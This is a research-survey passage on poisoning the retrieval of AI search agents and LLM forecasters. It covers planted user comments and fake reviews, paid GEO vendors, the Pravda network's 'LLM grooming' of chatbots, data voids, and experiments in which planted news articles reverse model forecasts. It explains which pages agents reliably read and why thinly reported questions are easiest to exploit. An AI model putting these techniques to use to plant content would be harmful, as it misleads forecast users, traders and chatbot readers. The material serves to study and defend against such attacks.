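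Most forecasting questions are more like the opinion topic, because other publishers also write about the real people and institutions involved. The invented concept is a better guide to questions that almost nobody has reported on.

### When the planted text reaches the model

Instead of publishing a new page, an attacker can add a comment to one that AI systems already read. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, tested this on deep-research agents, which run many searches on a question and write a long report. The agents worded their searches differently each time but kept returning to the same Reddit threads and other user-written pages. An attacker may therefore be able to predict which pages an AI forecaster will read without predicting its exact searches.

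Zhang and colleagues did not post anything online. They intercepted the search results of three open-source agents and added about 13 words promoting an invented business or product to the excerpt from one frequently retrieved page. Exposure, the share of runs in which the planted text reached the agent, was 57% to 76%. For an agent called Co-STORM, the chance that the report mentioned the invented name was

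P(mention) = P(exposure) × P(mention | exposure) = 0.606 × 0.506 ≈ 0.31

According to the study's abstract, 38% to 51% of generated reports cite the planted text. In the results, however, that range is the share of reports that mention the invented name, counting only runs where the text reached the agent, so the overall success rate is lower. The share also varied widely by subject, with an invented cryptocurrency investment appearing in at most 30% of these reports and an invented roadside assistance service in at least two-thirds.

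All three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model. Zhang and colleagues couldn't test the attack on commercial agents without planting text on the live web, so they compared the sources those agents cited. User-written pages made up 12.1% of citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research but only 0.4% of those from OpenAI's Deep Research. Two forecasters with equally easy-to-mislead models could therefore differ greatly in their exposure to planted text because they use different sources.

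Once a page is in the search results, its rank matters a great deal. In *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, Luo and Chen (2026) collected ten real results for each of 225 product searches, mostly in Chinese, and replaced the main brand on some pages with an invented one. They kept each page's rank and address the same, then asked 12 models for recommendations. When only the first-ranked page was altered, the models recommended the invented brand in 2% to 27% of cases, depending on the model. When the only altered page ranked second to tenth, they recommended it in 1% to 4% of cases.

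With all top three pages altered, the rates ranged from 13.3% to 73.8% across models and averaged 42.7%. The widely quoted figures of 27% and 73.8% are therefore the rates for the most vulnerable models. Newer and larger models weren't reliably safer, and Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended the invented brand about three times as often as the smaller Gemini 3 Flash. Turning on step-by-step reasoning made two open models more vulnerable, by 9 and 18 percentage points.

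Knowledge of the real brands seems to protect a model. The average success rate was 22.8% for phones and computers, where the leading brands are famous, and 81.7% for restaurants and other dining.

The altered pages in Luo and Chen's study appeared alongside genuine ones. In *Attacks by Content*, Schlichtkrull (2025) gave 19 models a misleading document in each of 60 invented scenarios, with no other source to check it against, and asked whether to include it in a summary for the user. The models chose to include 62% to 98% of the documents. The models date from 2025 or earlier, but the result shows how much the defense depends on having other sources to read.

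### The trade in AI visibility

Companies already sell this kind of manipulation. On March 15, 2026, China Central Television's annual consumer-rights program exposed a market in fake reviews meant for AI assistants. The Cipher Brief reports that investigators used a tool called Liqing to publish reviews and rankings of the Apollo-9, a fitness tracker that did not exist, across the web. Chatbots were recommending it within hours, and some still were a day after the broadcast.

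Liqing and similar tools cost about $520 to $4,765 for three months on Chinese shopping sites. One provider claimed more than 200 clients and guaranteed a place in the top three recommendations on any AI platform. Liu and colleagues' results make that guarantee hard to believe, since even their most successful topics failed with some tools. Liu and colleagues also surveyed 13 GEO providers and found advertised entry prices from $280 a year to $1,130 a month in China and from $29 to $2,500 a month in the English-speaking market. Many of these services mainly monitor what AI tools say about a client or rewrite the client's pages, so not all of these prices include fake content.

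As a test, Liu and colleagues paid a Chinese vendor $14 to promote an invented imaging technique. Within 28 minutes the vendor had published 13 posts on five platforms, using accounts with a history of posts on unrelated subjects. An hour later Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, cited one of the posts and repeated its invented details. The test covered only one purchase, one topic and one chatbot, so it can't establish a success rate. But it shows that the delay can be far shorter than the days most tools took in the larger experiment, so an attacker could target even a forecasting question that closes the same evening.

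GEO isn't deceptive unless it involves false claims, fake reviews or a hidden sponsor. A hospital that adds a summary and real sources to an accurate page may improve the answers people get, so *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) scores GEO methods on both the usefulness of the answer and the visibility of the page.

An honest publisher who follows the common advice to add statistics could plant false information by accident. Kong and colleagues used a program to check the numbers in their rewritten product descriptions against the specifications, and it flagged all 80 descriptions produced by the method that adds statistics. The method had prompted a language model for more figures than the specifications contained.

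A publisher's intent is also hard to judge from a page alone. *GEO-Flag* (2026) tries to detect whether someone has optimized a page for AI search, but such a page can still be accurate, and planted articles aren't always optimized. Liu and colleagues suggest looking for patterns across pages instead, such as near-identical posts appearing on several platforms at once or an account that suddenly changes subject. They have not tested how well this works.

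Search companies fought ordinary spam because it annoyed nearly all their users. The Cipher Brief argues that they have much less commercial reason to fight political manipulation confined to obscure topics, because few users see it. That argument is weaker for a company that sells forecasts or bets on them, since a single wrong answer on an obscure question can cost it or its clients money.

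## Questions with too little reporting

Planted pages worked best in those experiments when nobody else had written about the subject. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft Bing coined the term "data void" for such gaps in 2018. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) applies it to search terms for which the relevant material is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic".

A search engine returns its best matches even when they are poor. On a well-covered subject, a planted page has to outrank many genuine ones, and the model then reads it alongside reports that may contradict it. In a data void, the planted page ranks near the top once it is indexed, and the model has little other information to use.

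Golebiewski and boyd describe five kinds of data void. When news breaks, people start searching before reporters publish. Manipulators can also invent a phrase and publish pages about it before pushing it into wider use. When writers abandon a term that people still search for, a new page on it ranks high because search engines favor fresh material. Political camps can use different words for related ideas, so a search in one camp's vocabulary misses the other's pages. Finally, some disturbing queries keep returning bad pages until somebody publishes better ones.

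### The Pravda network

The main dispute about data voids and AI concerns the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and officials. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, traced it to an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) reports that the network published an estimated 3.6 million articles a year but that few people read it, with one of its English-language sites averaging 955 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, inferred in *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) that the network's real audience was language models. The project calls this tactic "LLM grooming".

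Grooming could work through a model's training data or through its searches. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's research lab DFRLab, found that Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training data, held 37 articles from the Pravda network in November 2024 and about 40,000 in English a year later. That doesn't prove that any model learned from them. Common Crawl had also archived nearly 10,000 pages from another Russian operation, but DFRLab couldn't get Meta's Llama 3.1 to reproduce any of that material.

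Searches matter more for a forecaster, and the main evidence on them comes from audits of chatbots. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 of the network's false claims. For each claim, it used a neutral question, then a question that assumed the claim was true, and then a prompt meant to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the claim, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% did neither. Fifty-six answers, or 12%, linked to a Pravda article containing a false claim.

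In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reported much lower rates. They ran each of 13 prompts on ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, four times per chatbot in Britain and four times in Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported the false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site.

They took five prompts from NewsGuard, wrote five about details too obscure for anyone to have debunked, and wrote three about widely debunked claims. NewsGuard's prompts drew 14 of the 34 Pravda citations, the obscure details drew the other 20, and the widely debunked claims drew none. They argue that successful grooming should have produced citations on all kinds of topics, so they attribute the citations to data voids.

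### Why the rates differ

The two audits are much closer on how often chatbots cited Pravda (12% and 8%) than on how often they repeated its claims (33.55% and 5%). Part of the second gap comes from scoring, because NewsGuard counts answers that repeat a claim with a warning, while Alyukov and colleagues count only answers that confirm it. This probably explains only a little of the gap. Axios reported that in NewsGuard's 2024 audit of a different Russian operation, 152 of 570 answers repeated a claim outright and 29 did so with a disclaimer, so about a sixth of the answers that repeated a claim included a warning.

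The wording of the prompts probably matters more. NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and six of the ten chatbots repeated the false claim that he had. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it, and their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, lists no Pravda citations for that prompt. Forecasting questions also ask whether something has happened or will happen, so the lower rate that Alyukov and colleagues found is probably the better guide. NewsGuard also tested six more chatbots than they did, and some of those may have been weaker.

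Even the 5% may have had little to do with Pravda. Gemini gave about two-thirds of the answers that supported a false claim, but nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot. Chatbots don't link to everything they have read, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

Planted stories can affect forecasts even if few answers endorse them outright. Of the 30 answers that cited Pravda without using it to support a false claim, a third presented its stories as one side of "conflicting reports". A forecaster that treated an invented event the same way would give it a probability well above zero.

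Data voids and deliberate seeding can both contribute when chatbots repeat false claims. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that Pravda targets voids, because it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media have covered it. But a network that publishes millions of articles will fill some voids without aiming at them. NewsGuard itself has adopted the data-void explanation. Sadeghi (2025) writes in *AI and Data Voids* that chatbots were reliable on the Bucha massacre, which the world's press covered, but that several repeated a story about the death of a Danish F-16 instructor who did not exist. Sadeghi works for NewsGuard, which sells AI companies a product meant to catch such claims.

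It makes little difference to a forecaster whether the publisher meant to mislead a machine. Intent matters more for judging how far the Pravda results generalize. Those results come from mass publication that wasn't aimed at any particular question, and someone who writes specifically for one forecasting question with little reporting should be more successful at misleading a forecaster.

### The 2026 audits

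Later audits show how much the rate depends on which claims the auditors pick:

| Audit | Claims | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, 2025 | 15 that Pravda had spread | Repeats the claim, even with a warning | 33.55% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, 2025 | 13 prompts, ten of them narrow | Confirms the claim | 5% |
| Demos, 2026 | 50 from one Russian front organization | Treats the claims in a way that could help the campaign | 16.6% |
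| NPR and NewsGuard, 2026 | 30 from recent news | Doesn't debunk the claim | About 25% |
| GDI, 2026 | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | Repeats the claim, even with a warning | 70% and 71% |

The British think tank Demos collected 3,000 answers from five models in English, French and German. Al Jazeera's *باحثون للجزيرة نت* reports that besides the 16.6%, another 30.9% discussed the claims without saying they came from a disinformation source.

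NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) tested chatbots and search engines on Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods about current events, such as the claim that Ukraine had shelled one of its own historic monasteries. The chatbots left a false claim entirely unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did, while the AI summaries above those results did so more often. Google objected that people rarely type such queries. That is a fair point about ordinary users, but forecasters' questions are often obscure, so the objection is weak for them.

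GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested language models on subjects chosen because Kremlin-aligned sites promote them and the mainstream press has barely covered them. GDI, which studies online disinformation, collected 128 answers each from Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large. Claude repeated the sites' claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral in 71%. Many of those answers named the source or added a caveat, but about a fifth of all Claude's answers and a third of Mistral's presented the claim as true. Those rates are still high for current models, and they suggest that improvements in models have not removed this weakness on subjects with little reporting.

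One of GDI's questions was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Asked eight times, Mistral gave answers ranging from "no evidence" to a flat yes. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defense ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation.

GDI also excluded 191 known propaganda sites from Claude's searches. These sites appeared in 30 of 34 answers before the exclusion and in one after it, but the number of answers agreeing with the claim did not clearly change (10 in one condition, 13 in the other). Blocking a site doesn't supply the missing reporting, and the same claim may appear on other sites.

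Publishing a correction doesn't always help. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that several models gave misinformation both before and after it published articles on the claims. Publishing a large number of articles doesn't guarantee that chatbots will cite a propaganda site. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports that the German-language Pravda site has published more than 800,000 articles, but that only two answers named the network as a source when journalists at the German broadcaster NDR put 30 queries to chatbots.

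### Which forecasting questions are thin

A national election produces polls, candidate interviews and thousands of articles, while a town council vote may produce only a list of candidates and a story or two in a local paper. Suppose a forecaster keeps the 15 most relevant articles, as Halawi and colleagues' system does. For the national election, a planted article has to outrank dozens of genuine ones to be included, and is then one of 15. If the search finds only two genuine articles about the council vote, the planted one is easily included and makes up a third of the evidence.

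Small companies have a similar problem. Few reporters follow them, and much of what a search returns may be their own press releases, so a forecaster that distrusted every uncorroborated press release would discard most of its evidence.

A forecasting system may find little reporting on a question because it doesn't search in the right language. Halawi and colleagues' system takes only English-language articles, so a Finnish municipal vote could be widely covered in Finnish papers and still look unreported. Reliable coverage can also be sparse in the language itself. Sadeghi cites tests in which chatbots were especially likely to cite Pravda in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian. But some differences between languages have other causes. In an audit described in Channel 24's *Заставляют врать о войне*, the Chinese model DeepSeek endorsed Russian propaganda in two of its seven Russian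 answers (29%) and in none of its English or Ukrainian ones. The difference rests on only two answers, and missing coverage is unlikely to explain it because the claims concerned heavily reported events such as Bucha.

Coverage of breaking news is thin only at first, so a forecaster misled by planted content in the first hour may recover if it updates its forecast the next day, but not if it answers only once. Questions written before anyone has reported on the subject are exposed for longer, because the first page to use a question's wording may be the only one for weeks.

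A question can have too little reporting even when its subject is famous. Reporters cover the war in Ukraine every day, but few can confirm who holds the village of Volnoye. Whether Russia will control Volnoye by the end of the month is a natural forecasting question, and a forecaster that counts articles about the war would greatly overestimate how much evidence it has.

### What silence says

A careful reader who sees a surprising report looks for others. If a prime minister had resigned, every major outlet would report it, so a lone report is probably false. This reasoning is much weaker for a town councillor, whose resignation few outlets would cover, as a short calculation shows.

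A likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. If the report and the silence of other outlets are separate pieces of evidence, then

odds after reading = odds before × LR(report) × LR(silence)

Suppose a forecaster gives a resignation a 5% chance, or odds of 1 to 19. It then reads a report that the resignation has happened, and it considers such a report 20 times as likely to appear if it is true as if it is false. The odds become 20 to 19, or a 51% chance.

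Now suppose that *n* outlets would cover a real resignation and that the search would find each one's story with probability *q*, independently of the others. The chance of finding none is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If nobody has resigned, there is no genuine story to find and silence is nearly certain, so (1 − *q*)ⁿ is also the likelihood ratio of silence. With *q* at 0.2, these invented figures give:

| Who resigned | Outlets that would report it | LR(silence) | Forecast |
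|---|---|---|---|
| Prime minister | 20 | 0.012 | 1.2% |
| Town councillor | 1 | 0.8 | 46% |

The same false report therefore leaves one forecast close to zero and the other close to 50%. Silence from the 20 outlets is also weaker evidence against the report if they all reprint one news agency, because they will all miss any story the agency misses. It is almost no evidence in the first minutes after an event, when a search would not yet find real stories.

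AI forecasters may fail to use a lack of reporting even when it is informative. If a system passes along only summaries of the articles it found, the model doesn't see that a search came back empty. Even when an article states that nothing has happened, the model may give that too little weight, as in the McCarthy forecast. A chatbot can decline to answer when it finds too little. The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information* reports that refusals in NewsGuard's audits fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero a year later, after chatbots gained web search, while the share of answers repeating false claims rose to 35%. A forecaster has to return a number, and the safest one is usually close to the base rate.

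Operators could use their own records to estimate how little reporting a question has. Halawi and colleagues' system already rates every article for relevance, so it can count the relevant ones for each question. That count would include planted articles, and five copies of one story would count as five reports. The audits are cruder, since they sort claims into covered and uncovered groups. Qian's test of corpus size varied the size of the whole collection, not the number of genuine reports on each question. To measure how well coverage protects a forecast, researchers would need to count the independent reports on each question and compare that count with how far a planted article moves the probability.

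### Whether thin questions are worth attacking

Questions that few reporters cover often interest few traders or clients. A manipulator may move the forecast for a council seat by 40 points and find nobody willing to bet more than a few dollars on it. This is a good reason not to use the success rate of manipulation on obscure questions to estimate the likely damage, and it probably applies to most such questions considered individually.

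It fails when a fact with little reporting affects something valuable. Control of a village can influence forecasts about a ceasefire, and a false report about a small supplier can influence forecasts about the large company that depends on it. When news breaks, even a heavily traded question can have little reporting for a few minutes. Some forecasts also matter to people who never trade on them, such as a bank deciding whether to lend to a small company.

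Elections in smaller countries have high stakes, but fewer reporters cover them. Glavcom's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи*, relaying a Bloomberg investigation, describes leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian contractor under US, British and EU sanctions. They include a proposal, made less than two months before Armenia's parliamentary election, for an Armenian site modeled on Wikipedia that would promote pro-Russian narratives. Bloomberg found three similar sites, which their hosting company later blocked. The documents are evidence of intent, but they don't establish that the sites changed any chatbot's answers.

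## How planted articles move the probabilities of small open models

The experiments so far measured false answers, citations and product recommendations. In September 2026, Lu and Zhang published a large test of how planted news changes forecast probabilities, using small open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and 500 questions with known outcomes. After one article was planted per question, 56% of the forecasts that had gone against the attacker's desired outcome reversed. Some of them would have reversed anyway, so the figure means little without the right controls.

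### Measuring movement in a forecast

The basic measure is the directional shift, which is how far a planted article moves a system's forecast in the attacker's direction, relative to the clean forecast the system makes without it. The reversal rate is the share of forecasts starting on the wrong side of 0.5 for the attacker that crossed to the other side.

These measures can rank two changes differently. A rise from 0.45 to 0.55 is a reversal with a shift of only 0.10, while a rise from 0.05 to 0.45 is a shift of 0.40 but not a reversal. The larger shift would usually matter more to a trader, but the reversal would matter more to someone who acts only when the forecast is above 0.5.

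A forecast can also cross 0.5 by chance. Lu and Zhang ran each clean forecaster twice to measure this noise. Their standard forecaster's probabilities differed by 0.06 on average between runs, and 12% of its forecasts reversed. When Zhang and Stadie repeated clean forecasts of stock returns, 17% reversed. Noise can only raise the reversal rate, since a forecast that starts on the attacker's side and moves to the other side isn't counted.

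Any new article may move a forecast, even one that favors neither side. Lu and Zhang therefore also gave the forecasters five balanced placebo articles per question and subtracted the effect. The clean forecast cancels out, which leaves a direct comparison of the two kinds of article:

net shift = (1/*M*) Σᵢ *d*ᵢ [ *f*ᵢ(planted) − *f*ᵢ(placebo) ]

where *M* is the number of questions, *f*ᵢ is the forecast on question *i*, and *d*ᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on the direction the attacker wants.

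Leaks of later news can distort tests of an attack as well as tests of accuracy. A leaked report of the real outcome would counteract a planted article that contradicts it and reinforce one that agrees. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested Google's date filter on 393 resolved questions. For 71% of them, at least one page contained major information from after the cutoff, and for 41%, a page gave away the answer. Forecasts based on pages with strong leaks had a Brier score of 0.10, compared with 0.24 for forecasts based on clean pages (lower is better). *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* points out that even an article that is never updated can leak, because the comments and sidebars around it may show current material.

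Lu and Zhang avoided the problem by using the date a crawler saved each article, which the publisher can't change. Publishers can put any date on a page, and the page dates in their corpus ran from 1995 to 2029. They found no violations of the cutoff among 10,000 retrieved articles.

### Two earlier tests

Two earlier studies gave forecasters a false article directly, so neither tested whether a search would find it. In *FutureX*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) built fake web pages for five questions, including who would win the 2026 NBA championship and who would come second in New York's mayoral election. Each question included a link to its fake page, described as breaking news. The pages misled deep-research agents from OpenAI, ByteDance and Alibaba in all five cases, and Google's Gemini in none. Zeng and colleagues kept revising a page until it worked, so the result shows that these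 agents could be fooled but not how often an ordinary planted article would fool them.

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) added one misleading article to the prompt for each of 489 questions. They tested an 8-billion-parameter model that its developer had trained specifically for forecasting. The model adopted the false evidence and openly cited it on 81.2% of the questions, adopted it without mentioning it on another 2.5%, and considered but rejected it on 14.7%. Someone reading the model's reasoning would therefore usually see which article had influenced it, but would still have to find out that the article was false.

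### 500 questions and 17.4 million articles

Lu and Zhang took their questions from ForecastBench, which had collected them from prediction platforms. Two-thirds came from Polymarket, and only 15% of the events happened. The corpus contained 17.4 million English-language news articles from about 10,600 publishers, and the forecasters could search articles from the 60 days before each question's forecast date.

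All three forecasters follow roughly the same steps as Halawi and colleagues' system, but they differ in the model and in how they filter articles:

- The standard forecaster uses Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. It keeps up to ten articles with a relevance rating of at least 4 out of 6.
- The stricter forecaster uses the same model but keeps at most five articles, each rated at least 5. Its instructions also stress base rates and tell it to be skeptical of speculative or single-source reports.
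- The Hermes forecaster has the standard settings but runs on Hermes 3, a model based on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

Qwen also wrote the planted articles, which were 350 to 500 words long and resembled ordinary news reports. They weren't allowed to mention forecasting or say that the question had already been settled. Lu and Zhang didn't tune the articles to the search system.

### How far the forecasts moved

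With five planted articles per question, all three forecasters moved in the attacker's direction by much more than the placebo had moved them:

| Forecaster | Answer the attacker wanted | Average shift | Shift net of placebo | Reversals | Reversals with placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | 0.215 | 0.179 | 74% | 30% |
| Standard | No | 0.097 | 0.133 | 62% | 17% |
| Stricter | Yes | 0.290 | 0.221 | 77% | 23% |
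| Stricter | No | 0.077 | 0.147 | 65% | 24% |
| Hermes | Yes | 0.157 | 0.127 | 76% | 32% |

When the attacker wants a no, the net shift is larger than the raw shift because the planted articles also had to offset the rise in forecasts that the placebo articles caused. Articles written by Qwen also worked on Hermes, a model from another family, so an attacker doesn't need to know which model a forecaster uses.

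Articles arguing for yes raised the stricter forecaster's Brier score from 0.184 to 0.432, while the placebo raised it only to 0.227. Articles arguing for no reduced accuracy much less, and sometimes improved it, because most of the events didn't happen.

Lu and Zhang also varied the number of planted articles, using the standard forecaster and an attacker who wanted a yes. One article reversed 56% of the opposing forecasts, three reversed 70%, five reversed 74% and ten reversed 89%. The average shift with one article was 0.13, about half the 0.27 shift with ten.

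These reversal rates include forecasts that would also have reversed with placebo articles. Five placebo articles reversed 30% of the same forecasts, and about 12% reversed by chance alone. A single planted article therefore probably added between 26 and 44 percentage points. A test with one placebo article would narrow that range.

The effect was also weaker on Metaculus questions, where five articles arguing for yes reversed 58% of opposing forecasts, compared with 74% on Polymarket questions. Lu and Zhang describe the Metaculus questions as having longer horizons and more detailed resolution rules. The difference is uncertain because there were only 57 Metaculus questions.

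### Rank, similarity and share of the evidence

When a planted article came first in the search results, the forecaster's probability shifted by 0.26 on average. The average shift fell to 0.08 when the highest-ranked planted article was seventh or lower, and to about zero when the search found none. The shift also grew with the similarity between the planted article and the search query. It was largest, at 0.39, when planted articles made up at least three-quarters of what the forecaster kept.

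The last figure fits the earlier argument that questions with little genuine reporting are the most exposed. But Lu and Zhang deliberately varied only the number of articles. For rank and share, they compared questions within the five-article run, and the questions where planted articles dominated may also have been ones the model knew little about.

Relevance filtering didn't help. The filter gave planted articles an average rating of 5.8 out of 6, compared with 3.4 for genuine ones.

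### Publisher labels and the stricter filter

Lu and Zhang attached different publisher names to the same articles. The forecaster's probability shifted by an average of 0.215 with major news agencies, 0.212 with obscure sites and 0.214 with the outlets that appeared most often in the corpus. They conclude that where a report comes from does not affect the forecast.

That may be the wrong explanation. The model forecasts from short summaries, and the prompts Lu and Zhang print don't ask for the publisher's name to be kept. If the summaries left it out, the model couldn't have used it. Either way, an attacker gains nothing by imitating Reuters, but the remedy would be different. A developer could pass the publisher's name to the model and test again before concluding that small models can't judge sources.

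The stricter of the two Qwen forecasters was more accurate, but its probabilities moved further when the attacker wanted a yes. Lu and Zhang attribute this to its filter, which removed genuine articles faster than planted ones. On average, 3.7 of the five articles it could keep were planted (74%), compared with 4.1 of ten (41%) for the standard forecaster. The instruction to distrust single-source reports did little against five articles that appeared to confirm one another.

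The evidence that stricter filtering makes a forecaster *more* vulnerable is mixed, though, and it is safer to conclude only that stricter filtering gave no protection. The two versions had different instructions as well as different filters, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The stricter forecaster also started lower, with an average clean forecast of 0.39 instead of 0.49, which gave it more room to rise. As a share of that room, the net shifts toward yes were almost equal, at 36% and 35%. When the attacker pushed toward no, the stricter forecaster moved slightly further but had a smaller increase in reversals over the placebo (41 points against 45).

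### From 0.15 to 0.95

One question was whether Tether, the company behind a widely used cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar, would become insolvent in 2025. The prediction market put the chance at 9%, and the standard forecaster put it at 15% without planted articles. With five planted articles, all of which passed the relevance filter, the forecaster put it at 95%. Tether did not become insolvent, so the forecaster's Brier score on the question worsened from 0.0225 to 0.9025.

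The forecast's odds rose from about 0.18 (0.15/0.85) to 19 (0.95/0.05). The model therefore treated the five articles together as about 108 times as likely to appear if Tether was going to fail as if it wasn't. Its reasoning described them as confirmed developments and explicitly discounted the base rate. But all five had one author, so they deserved no more weight than a single unconfirmed report. A ratio that high might be reasonable for five independent reports of a bankruptcy.

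The planted article that Lu and Zhang reproduce reports that Tether has filed for bankruptcy. This barely follows their rule against stating that the question has been settled, because anyone who believed the article would be right to answer close to 100%. Articles like this one test whether the model doubts a false report, and reveal little about how well it weighs ambiguous evidence. The article is also not especially convincing. It quotes an analyst named Jane Doe from "XYZ Investment Bank", which would probably have led a human editor to reject it.

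The Tether question is also an extreme case, taken from a list of the largest shifts in the study. Its shift of 0.80 is nearly four times the average for the same attack. For another question on the list, whether Nice would win the French football league, the forecast rose from 0.25 to 0.85 when the market gave the club a 1% chance.

The matching placebo article also made insolvency seem more likely. It reported that regulators had subpoenaed Tether's financial records and that the company had fallen almost $1 billion short of its reserve requirements. If many placebo articles were slanted like this, subtracting their effect would understate the effect of the planted articles. Zhang and Stadie used a cleaner control, a genuine news article that the system hadn't retrieved. It moved 17% of prediction-market forecasts across 0.5, compared with 52% for a fabricated article, so the false claim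 still seems to account for most of the effect.

### Reaching the forecaster

Lu and Zhang added their articles to the corpus in memory without publishing them. This was the ethical choice, but their experiment therefore leaves out the indexing delays and failures that affect planted pages on the open web.

The search also found planted articles unusually often, retrieving them for 84% of question-article pairs in Lu and Zhang's study. Exposure was only about 2% when Zhang and Stadie used the same general method, embedding search, on stock questions. Lu and Zhang's forecasters ran six queries per question and looked at the top 20 articles, while Zhang and Stadie's simplest system searched once and read five passages. A planted story about a large company also competes with all the other news about that company. The 56% reversal rate for one article therefore depends on the search as well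 as the model, and could be much lower with a different search.

### Forecasters that were already poor

The biggest reason for caution is that the forecasters were bad at forecasting before anyone attacked them:

| Forecast | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Market price | 0.074 |
| Always answering 15%, the share of events that happened | 0.127 |
| Qwen without news | 0.159 |
| Stricter forecaster with news | 0.184 |
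| Hermes without news | 0.192 |
| Hermes with news | 0.226 |
| Standard forecaster with news | 0.250 |

The standard forecaster was no more accurate than answering 50% every time, and reading the news made both models less accurate. The forecasters treated coverage of an event as a sign that it would happen. Their average forecast was 20% when the search supplied no articles and 46% when it supplied three to five. This also helps explain why placebo articles reversed so many forecasts. The news made the standard forecaster slightly better at ranking likely events above unlikely ones, but its probabilities were far too high overall.

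This probably inflated the reversal rates. A well-calibrated forecaster would have given most of these events a low probability, and a typical shift of 0.13 would have left many of those forecasts below 0.5. Larger models may also give less weight to surprising reports, as Lu and Zhang acknowledge.

But poor forecasting doesn't fully explain why planted articles move these models' probabilities. The stricter forecaster was considerably more accurate than the standard one, yet the articles moved its probabilities at least as much. The model that Sarfati and colleagues tested had been trained for forecasting but still adopted the false evidence on more than four-fifths of questions. A model can get better at estimating probabilities from true reports without getting better at recognizing false ones.

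## Frontier models and the designs of deployed forecasting systems

The small models in Lu and Zhang's tests were poor forecasters. In a preprint, Zhang and Stadie tested whether better models or better-designed systems would resist planted articles. They used five recent models from five companies and rebuilt two systems from published descriptions: Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster and the Grok system that xAI entered in ForecastBench. All five models usually followed a planted article once they had read it. The rebuilt systems were also far more likely than simpler forecasters to find one, because they search so widely.

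### One article per question

One question asked how far Disney's shares would move in the five days after June 26, 2026. The rebuilt Grok system forecast a rise of 1.4%, with seven of its eight runs predicting a rise. Zhang and Stadie then added an article about an invented $2.5 billion fine from US regulators to the system's news archive. The system's own search found the article, and the forecast changed to a fall of 2.4%, with seven of the eight runs predicting a fall.

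The attacker in these experiments knew only the question and the direction in which to push the forecast. The experiments used 183 questions about stocks, mostly one-day or five-day returns, and 308 yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench, Polymarket and Kalshi about sports, politics and economic releases. A stock forecast counted as reversed if the predicted return changed sign to the attacker's side, and a yes-or-no forecast counted as reversed if the probability crossed 0.5.

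Language models other than those being tested wrote the articles. Stock articles reported an event without a price figure or a forecast, and articles for prediction-market questions were not allowed to state the outcome. Zhang and Stadie kept a stock article only if it moved another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, in the intended direction. The stock results therefore cover only articles that had already worked on one model, and an attacker who skipped that check would probably do somewhat worse.

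The researchers tested eight forecasting systems. Five search once and forecast from five passages, and they differ mainly in how they search. A sixth repeats one of those searches eight times and takes the median forecast. The other two are the rebuilt AIA and Grok systems. The researchers ran each test in two versions. In the forced version, they placed the planted article at the top of what the model read, which shows how often a model follows an article it has seen. In the other version, they added the article to the archive and let the system search as usual, which also shows how often the system finds it.

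### What happens once a model reads it

When the planted article was guaranteed to be among the text they read, systems that run a single search reversed 82% of opposing forecasts on stocks and 74% on prediction-market questions. The stock figure pools results from GLM-5.3 Flash, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6, and the prediction-market figure also includes Grok 4.20.

| Model | Reversals, stocks | Reversals, prediction markets |
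|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | Not tested |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 75% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 83% | 73% |
| GPT-5.6 | 87% | 77% |
| Grok 4.20 | 97% | 74% |

The noise floor was 17% on stocks, where many forecasts start so close to zero that a small change flips the sign. It was 5% on prediction-market questions, so the article caused nearly all of the reversals there.

Articles about politics reversed 88% of opposing forecasts, compared with 83% for economic releases and only 51% for sports. Zhang and Stadie don't test why. One possibility is that a single piece of news, such as an injury, rarely decides a match, while a false report of a political deal can nearly settle the question.

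A genuine article in the same position had much less effect. On stocks, it changed the decision a user would make from the forecast (up, down or too small to act on) in 22% of runs, compared with 64% for the planted article, and it typically moved the forecast by 0.2 percentage points instead of 1.0. This rules out the explanation that any new document would have had the same effect. But the planted articles reported large events chosen to affect the answer, so the comparison doesn't show that the models treat false news differently from true news. A genuine report of an equally large event might, and should, move the forecast just as far.

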